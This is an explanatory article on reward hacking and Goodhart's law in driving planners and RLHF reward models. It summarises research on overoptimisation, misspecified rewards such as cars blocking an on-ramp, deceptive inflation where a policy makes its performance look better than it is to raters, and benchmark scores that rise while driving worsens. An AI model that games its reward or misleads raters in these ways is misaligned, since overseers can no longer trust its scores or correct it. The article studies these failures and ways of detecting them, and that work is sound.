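Training with a constraint is harder, however. A common method treats the constraint as a weighted sum and adjusts the weight on collisions, $\lambda$, during training, raising it while collisions exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below. This usually controls the average risk across all scenes. A planner could then choose the overtake with a 2% collision risk in one scene out of 20 and still average 0.1%, provided the other 19 carried no risk, so engineers may need separate limits for different kinds of scene.

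They also have to measure the risk. After $n$ simulated runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Showing that a manoeuvre meets the 0.1% limit therefore takes about 3,000 collision-free runs, and the result holds only if the simulated cyclist and oncoming driver behave like real ones.

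## Why can optimising a proxy preference make behaviour worse?

Training a planner to keep its measured collision risk below a limit mostly favours safe plans, but some plans score well only because the simulator underestimates their risk, and harder training finds more of these. A reward model fitted to people's choices has the same weakness. In general, a measure tends to become a worse guide once people make it a target, which economists call Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart.

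A proxy preference can differ from what people want for four reasons, and collecting more labels doesn't fix them all:

| Cause | In the cyclist scene | Do more labels of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the labels | A tired rater clicks on the wrong plan | Yes, because random slips average out |
| Systematic error in what raters see or value | Every rater watches from above, where a narrow gap looks wide | No, they repeat the mistake |
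| A reward model used far from its data | Raters compared following with waiting, but training produces a swerve that nobody has rated | Only if they cover the new plans |
| An incomplete specification | The score counts collisions and lost time but not the cyclist's fright | No, someone has to add what is missing |

### Random noise only shrinks the gain

Suppose a planner proposes 100 plans and software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Each plan has a true quality $Q$ and a proxy score $P=Q+E$, where $E$ is the proxy's error. Suppose $Q$ and $E$ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

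The standard deviation of $P$ is then $\sqrt{1+1}=1.41$. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan scores about 3.55. Quality and error vary by the same amount, so on average each contributes half of that score, and the winner's true quality is about 1.77.

The chosen plan's average true quality is 1.77, which is lower than its proxy score of 3.55 and the 2.51 that choosing by true quality would have given. It is still far better than 0, the average for a plan picked at random, and choosing from 1,000 plans raises it to 2.29. If the proxy's error has a standard deviation of $s$, the plan with the highest proxy score out of 100 has an average true quality of $2.51/\sqrt{1+s^2}$, which shrinks as $s$ grows but never falls below zero.

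Noise of this kind makes a proxy less useful but not harmful, and repeated labels reduce the noise. Averaging four raters' independent scores for each plan lowers $s$ from 1 to 0.5 and raises the winner's true quality to 2.24.

Label noise can do more damage once a reward model is trained on it. A wrong label for one plan also changes the model's scores for similar plans, so the errors are no longer independent. Training can then push the planner towards a whole group of plans that the model overrates because of a few wrong labels.

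### What turns a gain into a loss

Behaviour gets worse when the highest scores go to bad plans. This can happen even if the proxy is right about nearly everything.

Suppose one plan in 1,000 squeezes between the bicycle and the kerb. No rater has seen such a plan, and the reward model happens to give it 10, although its true quality is −5. All the other plans are as before:

| Plans to choose from | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true quality | True quality without the rare bad plan |
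|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.13 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | −2.32 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | −5.00 | 2.72 |

A set of 100 plans includes the bad plan about 10% of the time, and a set of 1,000 includes it 63% of the time. The proxy score rises with each row of the table, while the true quality rises slightly and then falls sharply. Checking the reward model on ordinary plans would hardly reveal the problem, because the bad plan lowers the correlation between score and quality only from 0.71 to 0.65.

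Systematic error can make the proxy rise as true quality falls, even without any rare plan. Suppose that each ten centimetres a car moves closer to a cyclist lowers true quality by 1, but the time saved and a flattering camera angle add 1.5 to the proxy's error. The proxy then rises by 0.5 for every ten centimetres.

### How researchers define and measure the reversal

Skalse, Howe and colleagues proposed a formal definition in 2022, which Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, restate. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average total that policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if a set of policies contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

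$$J_1(\pi)>J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)<J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ looks like an improvement under the first reward and is a step backwards under the second.

This test is strict because two rewards that trade clearance against time at even slightly different rates will rank some pair of planners in opposite orders, namely a pair whose own trade-off falls between those rates. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every possible policy is allowed, including random mixtures, two rewards pass only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Nearly every useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle, but the definition doesn't establish whether training will find the policies that make it hackable.

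Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan give a more practical definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (2025). The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising that proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the reversal in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge every output would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised outputs to score well on the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, but the score from the large model rose and then fell.

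When software kept the best of $n$ outputs, the large model's score followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved from the original model, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ controls the decline. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for example, it peaks at $d=2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 outputs, and is back to its starting value at $d=4$. For reinforcement learning, the curve was $d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$. Larger proxy models and more labels both gave better results.

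Independent Gaussian noise can't produce such a peak, so the smaller models must have made errors that grew as the outputs changed. But no human judged these outputs, so the experiment doesn't measure how inaccurate a reward model fitted to people's choices would become.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model, also overoptimise, and that quality often started to fall before the first pass through the training data ended.

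### When training leaves the reward model's data behind

A reward model can predict every label correctly while relying on the wrong feature. Suppose raters watch clips of cars passing a cyclist and prefer those that leave plenty of room, but the cars that leave the most room are also the slowest. "More room is better" and "slower is better" explain the labels equally well, and testing on new pairs from the same scenes won't show which rule the reward model has learned. If it has learned to favour low speed, training the planner with it will produce slow passes that may still be too close.

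In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Tien, He and colleagues found that their learned rewards made very few errors on test comparisons but led to poor behaviour when an agent optimised them, because optimisation took the agent to situations outside the training data. Irrelevant features, noisy preferences and missing information about the scene all made the problem worse. In their main experiments, software generated the preferences from each task's true reward, so the failure doesn't depend on careless human raters.

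The usual repair is RLHF's penalty for leaving the reference policy. Its exact solution shows what it would do about the plan that squeezes past the bicycle, which the reference policy produces once in 1,000 times:

| Penalty strength β | Share of squeezing plans after training | Average true quality | Average true quality without such plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10% | −0.07 | 0.50 |
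| 1 | 89% | −4.34 | 1.00 |

A strong penalty prevents most of the damage but also gives up most of the possible gain. Engineers who don't know about the bad plan would probably choose the weakest penalty, because the planner's proxy score keeps improving. Gao and colleagues found that in their reinforcement learning runs the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point but didn't improve quality at any given distance.

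The standard penalty compares the probabilities of actions, so it can be small even when the car ends up somewhere very different. A slightly greater tendency to steer left at each step may put the car in the oncoming lane for long stretches. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in how often the agent visits each combination of situation and action, a method they call occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO).

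ORPO trusts the single proxy that engineers give it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward that has a chosen correlation $r$ with the proxy in the situations the reference policy visits. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of those rewards. If the true reward is one of them, the improvement over the reference policy is at least

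$$r\,\bar P-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\bar P^2}$$

in standard deviations of the true reward. Here $\bar P$ is the policy's average proxy score, scaled so that the reference policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The quantity $\chi^2$ grows as the policy spends more time in situations that the reference policy rarely visits.

Suppose planner A has $\bar P=2$ and $\chi^2=5$. Planner B has a higher proxy score, $\bar P=3$, but is further from the reference policy, with $\chi^2=34$. If $r=0.9$, the formula guarantees an improvement of at least 1.36 for A but only 0.52 for B. If $r=0.4$, the lower bounds are −0.12 and −3.38, so neither planner is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy.

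Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks with hand-written rewards. In one, automated cars manage traffic where a road joins a motorway, and in another, the agent sets pandemic restrictions. The reference policy scores 0 in each column, and the worst-case scores come from whichever permitted reward would hurt that policy most:

| Method | Traffic, true reward | Traffic, worst case | Pandemic, true reward | Pandemic, worst case |
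|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 16.91 | −19,600 | −1.04 | −5,310,000 |
| ORPO with better visit estimates | 10.26 | −13,500 | 1.18 | −4,460,000 |
| Robust method | 12.70 | −268 | 1.25 | −63 |
| Robust method with known features | 16.46 | −11,900 | 3.65 | −682,000 |

ORPO's score of −1.04 in the pandemic task meets Laidlaw and colleagues' own definition of reward hacking, despite the penalty. ORPO and the robust method both use a network to estimate how often the new policy and the reference policy visit each situation. Much of the robust method's advantage in this task came from training that network for longer. The same change raised ORPO's score to 1.18.

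In the traffic task, the robust method earned a quarter less true reward than ORPO because it also guards against other possible rewards. The enormous worst-case losses were calculated for those possible rewards and did not occur in the simulator. The version with known features assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of quantities the engineers can list. It earned the most true reward in the pandemic task, but it gives much weaker protection if that assumption is wrong.

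The robust method also assumes that engineers know $r$. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case score, which was 0.3 for traffic, but the real correlation can't be found this way. The guarantee also doesn't cover situations that the reference policy never visits, which would include overtaking a cyclist if the policy had never done so.

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust plans that they score differently. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that such ensembles reduced overoptimisation in language models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles don't eliminate it, because models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. In a chatbot test by Liu and colleagues, which again used a large model in place of human judgement, an ensemble brought only a limited improvement over the reference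 policy.

### When the written goal leaves something out

A reward can also be wrong before any model learns it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt showed this with traffic merging onto a motorway in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). The aim was to keep journeys short, but the hand-written proxy rewarded high mean speed, so automated cars learned to block the on-ramp and stop other vehicles from merging.

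Suppose the proxy is the mean speed of ten cars, nine on the motorway and one waiting to join. If the tenth car merges, all ten slow to 20 metres per second. If it stays blocked, the other nine travel at 25 and it stays at 0, so the mean is 22.5. Blocking the ramp therefore scores higher, even though the tenth driver never reaches their destination.

The policy optimised the reward as specified, so the failure did not come from human labels or errors in a reward model. Pan and colleagues also found that more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, sometimes with a sudden change in behaviour. A flaw in the proxy reward that is harmless with a small planner may therefore cause harm with a larger one.

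In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues audited hand-written rewards from published research on autonomous driving. They developed eight checks, which include looking for missing quantities and loopholes and testing whether the reward ranks drives as a person would. They found flaws in nearly all the rewards they examined.

One check works out how much risk the reward accepts. Suppose a planner earns 100 for reaching its destination, loses 50 for a crash and gets 0 for staying parked. If it completes a share $p$ of its trips and crashes on the rest, driving is worth more than staying parked whenever

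$$100p-50(1-p)>0$$

That is true for any $p$ above one third, so this reward would approve of a car that crashes on 60% of its trips.

The same check reveals a weakness in PDMS, which gives 0.583 for standing still faultlessly, 1 for full progress and 0 for hitting another road user. A car that crashes in 41% of scenes and makes full progress in the rest therefore has a higher average score than one that always stands still. A faultless car that makes half the possible progress scores 0.792, which is still less than the average for a car that crashes in 20% of scenes and makes full progress in the rest. A trained planner won't crash this often, because it can usually make progress safely. But where safety and progress conflict, the formula penalises a collision only lightly.

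Engineers usually repair a faulty reward by trial and error. They train an agent, notice something wrong, edit the reward and start again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate part of this with preference-based reward repair:

1. An agent trains on the reward that an engineer wrote.
2. A rater compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which can be quite poor.
3. A neural network learns a correction $g$ from these preferences, and the new reward is $r_{\text{written}}+g$.
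4. The agent trains on the corrected reward, and the process repeats.

Suppose the written traffic reward gives 22.5 to blocking the ramp, 21.5 to a smooth merging strategy that the agent hasn't tried, and 20 to the reference policy. A rater prefers the reference policy to blocking the ramp. Raising the reference policy's reward to 23 would fit that preference, but the agent would then just copy the reference policy. Lowering the reward for blocking to 19.5 would also fit, and the agent would then try smooth merging because it would have the highest reward.

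The training loss favours the second solution. It keeps $g$ near zero on pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. On pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly, the loss keeps $g$ near zero for the preferred behaviour, so most of the correction falls on the rejected one. Without these extra terms, an agent in a toy gardening task copied its reference policy and didn't explore other plants that needed water.

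The team tested the method on four tasks from Pan and colleagues, including the motorway merge. Engineers supplied the written rewards, but software generated the preference labels from each task's true reward. In three tasks, the method did significantly better than every competing method in at least one round of labelling. The exception was the traffic task, where learning a reward entirely from preferences worked about as well early on. No competing method did significantly better in any task once labelling had begun.

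Reward repair relies on the written reward containing useful information, and it failed to reach near-optimal behaviour when it started from a random reward. The repaired reward can also still be overoptimised. In an insulin-dosing task, performance eventually fell when a new agent trained on the repaired reward for much longer than the agents used during the repair.

The process can also stop too soon. Once the agent does better than the reference policy, raters' answers agree with the written ranking and give little signal for changing the correction. The agent would then keep merging smoothly even if a better strategy existed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that when the agent's behaviour stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof requires error-free labels based on decision quality, but the experiments used noisy labels based on total reward.

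In the gardening task, the method still worked with slightly noisier labels but did worse when the team doubled the noise setting. Doubling the setting would, for example, lower the chance of a correct label from 90% to 75% for a given pair. Real raters would also have to compare whole runs, which is harder than choosing between two short clips.

### When every rater misses the same thing

OpenAI's robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object is a clear case with real human labels.

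Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed such cases mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their model, a rater sees part of the scene, considers what could have happened in the rest and scores the average. Suppose a parked van hides the closest moment of a pass. The rater knows 90% of such passes are good, worth 8, and 10% are bad, worth −2. The average is 7, so the rater scores the hidden pass higher than a visible pass worth 6. If training then leads the planner to make only bad passes behind vans, raters who haven't updated their beliefs will still give 7 to passes worth −2.

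The paper calls this deceptive inflation, because the policy makes its performance look better than it is. It calls the opposite problem overjustification, where the policy performs worse in order to look good. For example, a car might swing far into the oncoming lane so that the camera shows plenty of room, when a smaller movement would have been safer.

These results come from theory and small experiments with simulated raters, so they don't show how often real raters would make such mistakes. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what the rater can see and correcting for it. They prove that this sometimes recovers the true reward up to a constant, but in other cases different rewards fit the same answers. Showing raters what the van hides could settle which reward is right in those cases, but collecting more labels can't.

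The reward model may also fail to learn how serious a danger is, even when raters notice it. A choice between two clips gives the same label whether the rejected car nearly hit someone or drove a little slowly. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ask people to give a reason along with their choice.

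The team first trained a world model, a learned simulator, on recordings of earlier drives in a car-racing game. A person then drove inside it for about five minutes, sometimes unsafely on purpose. The labeller watched pairs of clips from those drives and judged whether each was safe, meaning that the car didn't touch the grass or kerb. If only one clip was safe, it won automatically, and if both were safe, the labeller chose the better one.

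A preference for a safe clip over an unsafe one gets a label of 1, while a preference between two safe clips gets 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, training on a label of 0.75 moves the difference in reward towards $\log 3$, or about 1.1, whereas training on a label of 1 keeps increasing it. The learned reward therefore tends to favour safety when safety and speed conflict.

With 500 comparisons, the car trained on both preferences and reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone. Giving reasons added less than a second per comparison. The car slowed down for bends, and its game score was significantly lower than that of one of the two cars trained without reasons. For a car on a public road, leaving the road less often is probably worth driving more slowly.

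The tests compared ten drives by the best model of each type, so they don't show how much the result would change with another labeller or training run. When the researchers deliberately corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car still mostly avoided the grass. Wrong answers about unsafe clips did more harm. The method still worked with some of them, but failed once more than 15% were wrong.

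Justifications therefore assume that raters can recognise danger reliably, that someone has listed the relevant dangers in advance, and that the world model is good enough for planning. If a rater can't see that a pass was too close, they will label it safe, and that mistake will get extra weight. Two unsafe clips count as equal, so the reward model doesn't learn from such a pair that brushing the kerb is better than driving across the grass.

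### Testing the score before trusting it

Engineers can find several of these faults by trying to fool the evaluator (the reward model or judge that supplies the score). One kind of stress test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the road, and checks that the score stays the same. Another makes a plan worse in a known way, such as by moving it half a metre closer to the bicycle, and checks that the score falls. The Rater Feedback Score can fail the second kind because of its tolerances. Song and colleagues ran the first kind by swapping the order of the two paths shown to their judge.

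Kazantzidis and colleagues ran a similar test on their finished system. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass had little effect on the driving, but changing both made it significantly worse. They think the reward model had learned to score grey as good and green as bad. The labeller wanted the car to stay on the road, and colour had worked as a substitute for that throughout training.

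Another useful test is to keep optimising and see when the behaviour breaks, as in the insulin task. For a planner, engineers could train well past the intended stopping point in simulation and have people review the highest-scoring plans. This takes little labelling time because those plans are the most likely to expose an error.

A stress test finds only the faults that somebody thinks to test for, and it doesn't repair them. Once engineers find a loophole, they can change the reward, as Lu and colleagues did for DIAL, but the new version also needs testing, including in closed loop, where a planner that improved on recorded scenes can perform worse than before.

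Software can also monitor training for reward hacking. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six detectors for games, simulated robots and other test environments. In 2,156 episodes labelled by three experts, the detectors found 81.7% of the reward hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. The team chose the alarm thresholds using the same episodes, so performance on new tasks may be lower. Countermeasures reduced the frequency of hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled tests, but lowered performance by 9.1%.

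One detector flags unusual sequences of actions, which could include a car swerving correctly to avoid a child. Two others compare the proxy reward with the true one, which was possible because Shihab and colleagues had defined a true objective for every environment. No formula gives the true value of an overtake on a real road, so a team training a planner would have to use fresh human judgements of its latest plans, made by people who can see how close the car came to the bicycle.

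## Does a higher driving score mean better driving?

Fresh human judgements are slow to collect, but engineers can recompute a rule-based driving score as often as they like. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) recomputed scores under new conditions for planners that other teams had trained to raise PDMS or a close variant, and measured what else had changed.

Three of their test cases, ReCogDrive, Qwen-Drive and NoRD, build on vision-language models. Each comes in one version trained by imitation and another trained further with reinforcement learning. These are averages on NAVSIM's standard test scenes, before and after that further training, with PDMS on a scale from 0 to 1:

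| Planner | PDMS | Heading jitter | Driving-direction score | Largest gap between plan and drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.58 m → 0.89 m |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.61 m → 0.56 m |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.74 m → 0.75 m |

(The changes in Qwen-Drive's direction score and NoRD's gap are too small to distinguish from chance.)

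Heading jitter measures how much a plan wobbles. A plan has eight points half a second apart, which gives eight segments with headings $\theta_1$ to $\theta_8$, and the jitter in radians is

$$\sum_{i=2}^{7}\left|\theta_{i+1}-2\theta_i+\theta_{i-1}\right|$$

Jitter is zero on a straight path and on a steady bend. A plan that alternates between pointing 1.2 degrees left and 1.2 degrees right has a jitter of 0.50. Swinging 4 degrees each way gives 1.68, close to ReCogDrive-2B's average after reinforcement learning. At 5 metres per second, a vehicle following that plan would move about 17 centimetres sideways every half second, alternating left and right.

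ReCogDrive-2B gained four points of PDMS (out of 100) but its plans became much more jagged, while NoRD gained almost eleven points and its plans became smoother.

### How a requested path becomes one number

Zhu and colleagues write the score of a requested path $u$ as a chain of four steps:

$$S(u)=G\big(h(m(T(u)))\big)$$

Suppose the planner's path takes the car out 1.5 metres to pass the cyclist. In the execution step, $T$, a simulated controller steers towards that path, but the car moves out only 1.4 metres. The measurement step, $m$, records quantities such as peak jerk, which is 2 m/s³ here. The mapping, $h$, turns each quantity into a subscore, and this jerk earns a 1 for comfort. The aggregation, $G$, combines the subscores using the PDMS formula.

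Two different plans can get the same score if the formula omits the difference, if a threshold gives both values the same subscore, or if the controller smooths the difference away before the software measures anything.

### Driving the wrong way at no cost

PDMS gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of this by shifting route-following paths sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres without changing their speed. They kept 42 pairs in which both paths avoided collisions, stayed on the road, made nearly equal progress and had identical scores for comfort and time to collision.

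The wrong-way paths travelled an average of 8.80 metres against the direction of traffic, but the average difference in PDMS was 0.00002. If the formula had multiplied the score by the direction subscore, the average difference would have been about 0.80. So PDMS doesn't penalise a planner for staying in an empty oncoming lane after it passes the cyclist.

Wrong-way driving can increase because of the blind spot, but it doesn't have to. The direction score fell slightly for ReCogDrive-2B and rose for NoRD.

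### A comfort test that almost every plan passes

Only 410 of 291,504 evaluations (0.14%) failed the comfort test in PDMS. Because the comfort subscore is almost always 1, driving more smoothly rarely raises a planner's score. In a set of difficult scenes, two versions of the DiffusionDrive planner and the human drivers averaged only about a third of the permitted limit, even on whichever comfort measure came closest to its limit.

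The simulated car can't fail one of the six comfort checks, the one on sideways acceleration, because its motion model always sets that value to zero. Only another check, such as the one on turning rate, can catch a sharp swerve. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) adds that the limits come from expert driving sampled ten times a second, and that benchmark designers have reused them under other conditions without checking whether they still measure comfort.

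Training does produce changes below the limit. Zhu and colleagues tested Plan-R1, the small planner trained on a reward much like PDMS, in closed loop with traffic replaying recorded movements. Reinforcement learning raised its average peak forward jerk from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³, while the share of drives that passed the comfort test did not clearly change. The increase is small, and nobody tested whether passengers could feel it.

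Zhu and colleagues tried replacing the pass-or-fail comfort score with three different sliding scales, but *DiffusionDriveV2*, whose plans are very jagged, still beat its smoother predecessor each time. The scales couldn't reveal the jaggedness because the software measures comfort only after the controller has driven the planned path.

### The controller hides the wobble

To test the controller's effect directly, the team smoothed the plans from *DiffusionDriveV2* before passing them to the controller. They replaced each point except the first and last with the average of itself and its two neighbours. This removed 70% of the heading jitter on one set of scenes and 74% on another, but PDMS changed by −0.003 and +0.007, which is indistinguishable from no change.

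Speed can also vary with little effect on PDMS. When the team evened out the speeds in Qwen-Drive's plans without changing their routes, the largest rate of speed change fell from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s², while PDMS fell by only 0.0002.

If the controller removes a wobble, neither the passenger nor the cyclist will notice it, and Zhu and colleagues agree that a planner and controller that work well together are not a failure of the benchmark. But the wobble becomes a problem if the car's controller differs from the benchmark's, because PDMS did not penalize it.

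### The same training helps or harms, depending on how the car follows the plan

The team next let the planners drive in closed loop, using the simulator from *World Engine* (2026). The simulator rebuilds recorded scenes in 3D and renders what the cameras would see from wherever the car goes. Each of the 288 scenes lasted four seconds, and the planner made a new plan every half second. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

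Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of carrying out a plan. Suppose that half a second into the plan, the car should be 2.7 metres ahead, 0.2 metres to the left and travelling at 6 metres per second. With direct playback, the simulator gives the car exactly that position and speed. With a tracking controller, the car steers and accelerates towards them and may get only part of the way. They kept everything else the same, including each planner's first plan.

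| Planner | PDMS with tracking controller | Change | PDMS with direct playback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |

(Zhu and colleagues calculated the changes before rounding the scores.)

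With the tracking controller, reinforcement learning cut the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27, but with direct playback it raised the number from 26 to 111. Using the controller or playback also affects which planner looks best. After reinforcement learning, Qwen-Drive beats NoRD by 0.19 with the controller but loses by 0.27 with playback.

The reversal must depend on replanning, when the planner sees the result of its last plan and makes another, rather than on a poor first plan. When the simulator carried out Qwen-Drive's first plan for the full four seconds without replanning, switching from the controller to playback lowered the trained version's score by only 0.005.

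Qwen-Drive's speeds suggest how this might happen. Under playback, 83% of the trained version's plans had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead, but the next plan usually replaced that slowdown with a higher speed. Suppose a car is moving at 5 m/s, and its plan is to reach 6.5 m/s after half a second and return to 5 after one second. Under playback, the car reaches the full 6.5. The next plan starts from that speed and sets 7.2 m/s for the moment when the first plan had set 5. This upward revision of 2.2 m/s is about the measured average, and the car keeps speeding up even though each plan contains a slowdown. With the tracking controller, the average revision was only 0.58 m/s.

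In one scene the team chose as an illustration, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road. At the same junction, the version trained only by imitation stopped, moved off again and stayed on the road.

Real cars have controllers, so the tracking results are probably closer to what would happen on a road, and they favour reinforcement learning. But a real controller will differ from the simulated one, and the playback results show that the gain from reinforcement learning can depend heavily on such differences. Researchers can also easily use playback by accident. *World Engine* describes a tracking controller, but according to Zhu and colleagues, the software its team released plays plans back directly.

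*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), the developers' own paper, presents its open-loop and closed-loop results as evidence for reward-based training. The tracking results support that claim, but the playback results show that it holds only conditionally.

### Why did NoRD keep its gain?

NoRD improved nearly as much under playback as with the controller. It also improved on most of the behaviour that PDMS doesn't measure. This is evidence against the claim that optimising a driving score inevitably makes the driving worse.

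One possible reason is that NoRD chooses from a fixed set of trajectories derived from human driving, so it may have less freedom to produce a jagged path that happens to score well. Another possible reason is that it began with the lowest score of the group, which left more obvious faults to fix. A reward for staying close to human driving is not a sufficient safeguard by itself, because Qwen-Drive's training included such a reward and its gain still reversed.

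NoRD's gain holds up in both tests, but with the tracking controller its final score of 0.648 is below Qwen-Drive's score before reinforcement learning.

Its higher progress score is also easy to misread. PDMS gives no credit for progress in a scene where the car crashes or leaves the road, so

$$\text{average progress}=\text{share of scenes passed}\times\text{average progress in those scenes}$$

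NoRD passed 81.7% of NAVSIM's standard scenes before reinforcement learning and 92.3% after, while its progress in the scenes it passed barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.847. Its average progress across all scenes rose by 0.091, almost entirely because it passed more of them, although its planned speed fell slightly.

Zhu and colleagues don't claim that training deliberately exploited the controller, that the wobble that training removes causes the harm under playback, or that the speed revisions they describe explain the reversal. They present NoRD's fixed set of trajectories as a possible but untested explanation. Testing it properly would require training the same planner with and without that restriction.

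The scope is also narrow. The closed-loop scenes last four seconds, come from cases in which another planner failed, and contain traffic that doesn't react. The margins of error account for the choice of scenes but not for how much the results would change if the planners were retrained.

### A broader score removes some of the gains

Engineers can add what PDMS leaves out. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans with EPDMS, which also counts driving direction, ReCogDrive-2B's gain shrank from 0.042 to 0.019.

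They then ran the full test from NAVSIM's second version, in which each planner makes new plans for 450 recorded scenes and 5,462 artificial scenes where the car starts from a different position. The gains of the ReCogDrive models and Qwen-Drive became indistinguishable from zero. NoRD's score rose from 0.178 to 0.257.

One of the added checks compares the motion that results from successive plans. On the artificial scenes, the pass rate fell from 69% to 31% for ReCogDrive-2B and from 65% to 35% for Qwen-Drive, but rose from 53% to 56% for NoRD. ReCogDrive-2B and Qwen-Drive, whose successive plans became less consistent, are also the planners whose gains reversed under playback.

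*LaWanle* (2026) points out that even in this test, the benchmark generates its extra camera views in advance, near the human driver's path, so a planner never receives a view that results from its own plan.

### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

Across planners, PDMS predicts closed-loop results fairly well. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* collected published results for eight planners with scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, the simulated test in which other road users react. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. Among seven planners, distance from the recorded path was not reliably related to the closed-loop score.

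Of the parts of PDMS, progress predicted the closed-loop ranking best, with a correlation of 0.83, while collision avoidance had a correlation of only 0.45. The lower correlation doesn't mean that collisions matter less. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, so the scores barely distinguished them.

One exception is the planner SafeDrive, which beats another planner, VADv2, on every part of PDMS where they differ noticeably: collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and progress. Any formula that rewards those four things must rank SafeDrive higher, but in closed loop it scores 66.8 and VADv2 scores 76.2.

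The paper's explanation, penalties for slow driving, is doubtful. SafeDrive made more progress than VADv2 on NAVSIM, and the paper says elsewhere that the version of the closed-loop score it uses reports slow driving separately.

A correlation across eight planners also can't show whether training on PDMS improves driving, because the planners differ in their sensors, networks and training data. A better camera network may raise a planner's scores on both tests, but training directly on one test's formula may raise only that test's score.

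*World Engine* comes closer to an answer by training one base planner in several ways. The planner contains no language model. These are some of its results on the 288 rare and dangerous scenes, where success means four seconds without a collision or leaving the road:

| Further training | Open-loop PDMS | Closed-loop success | Closed-loop progress | Closed-loop PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
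| Recordings of common driving | 49.4 | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Recordings of rare events | 59.2 | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Artificial replays of rare events | 62.7 | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Simulated drives with varied traffic | 59.8 | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

Training on recordings of rare events raised the open-loop score by 12 points, but the planner still succeeded in 73% of scenes. Training on simulated drives gave almost the same open-loop score and raised the success rate to 89%. An engineer comparing only open-loop scores couldn't tell these two planners apart and would pick a third, trained on artificial replays, which makes the least progress of all.

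The difference probably comes from practice, since only the simulated drives include situations that the planner's own mistakes lead to.

The team also applied the method to a production system from Huawei. In simulation, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5%. On the road, the trained planner drove about 200 kilometres without a safety intervention, while the earlier version needed one. This distance is too short to establish much, because zero interventions in 200 kilometres is still compatible with a true rate of one every 67 kilometres.

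### Could a score from human raters fail in the same way?

All these scores are rule-based, so the results bear on rewards built from human preferences only by analogy.

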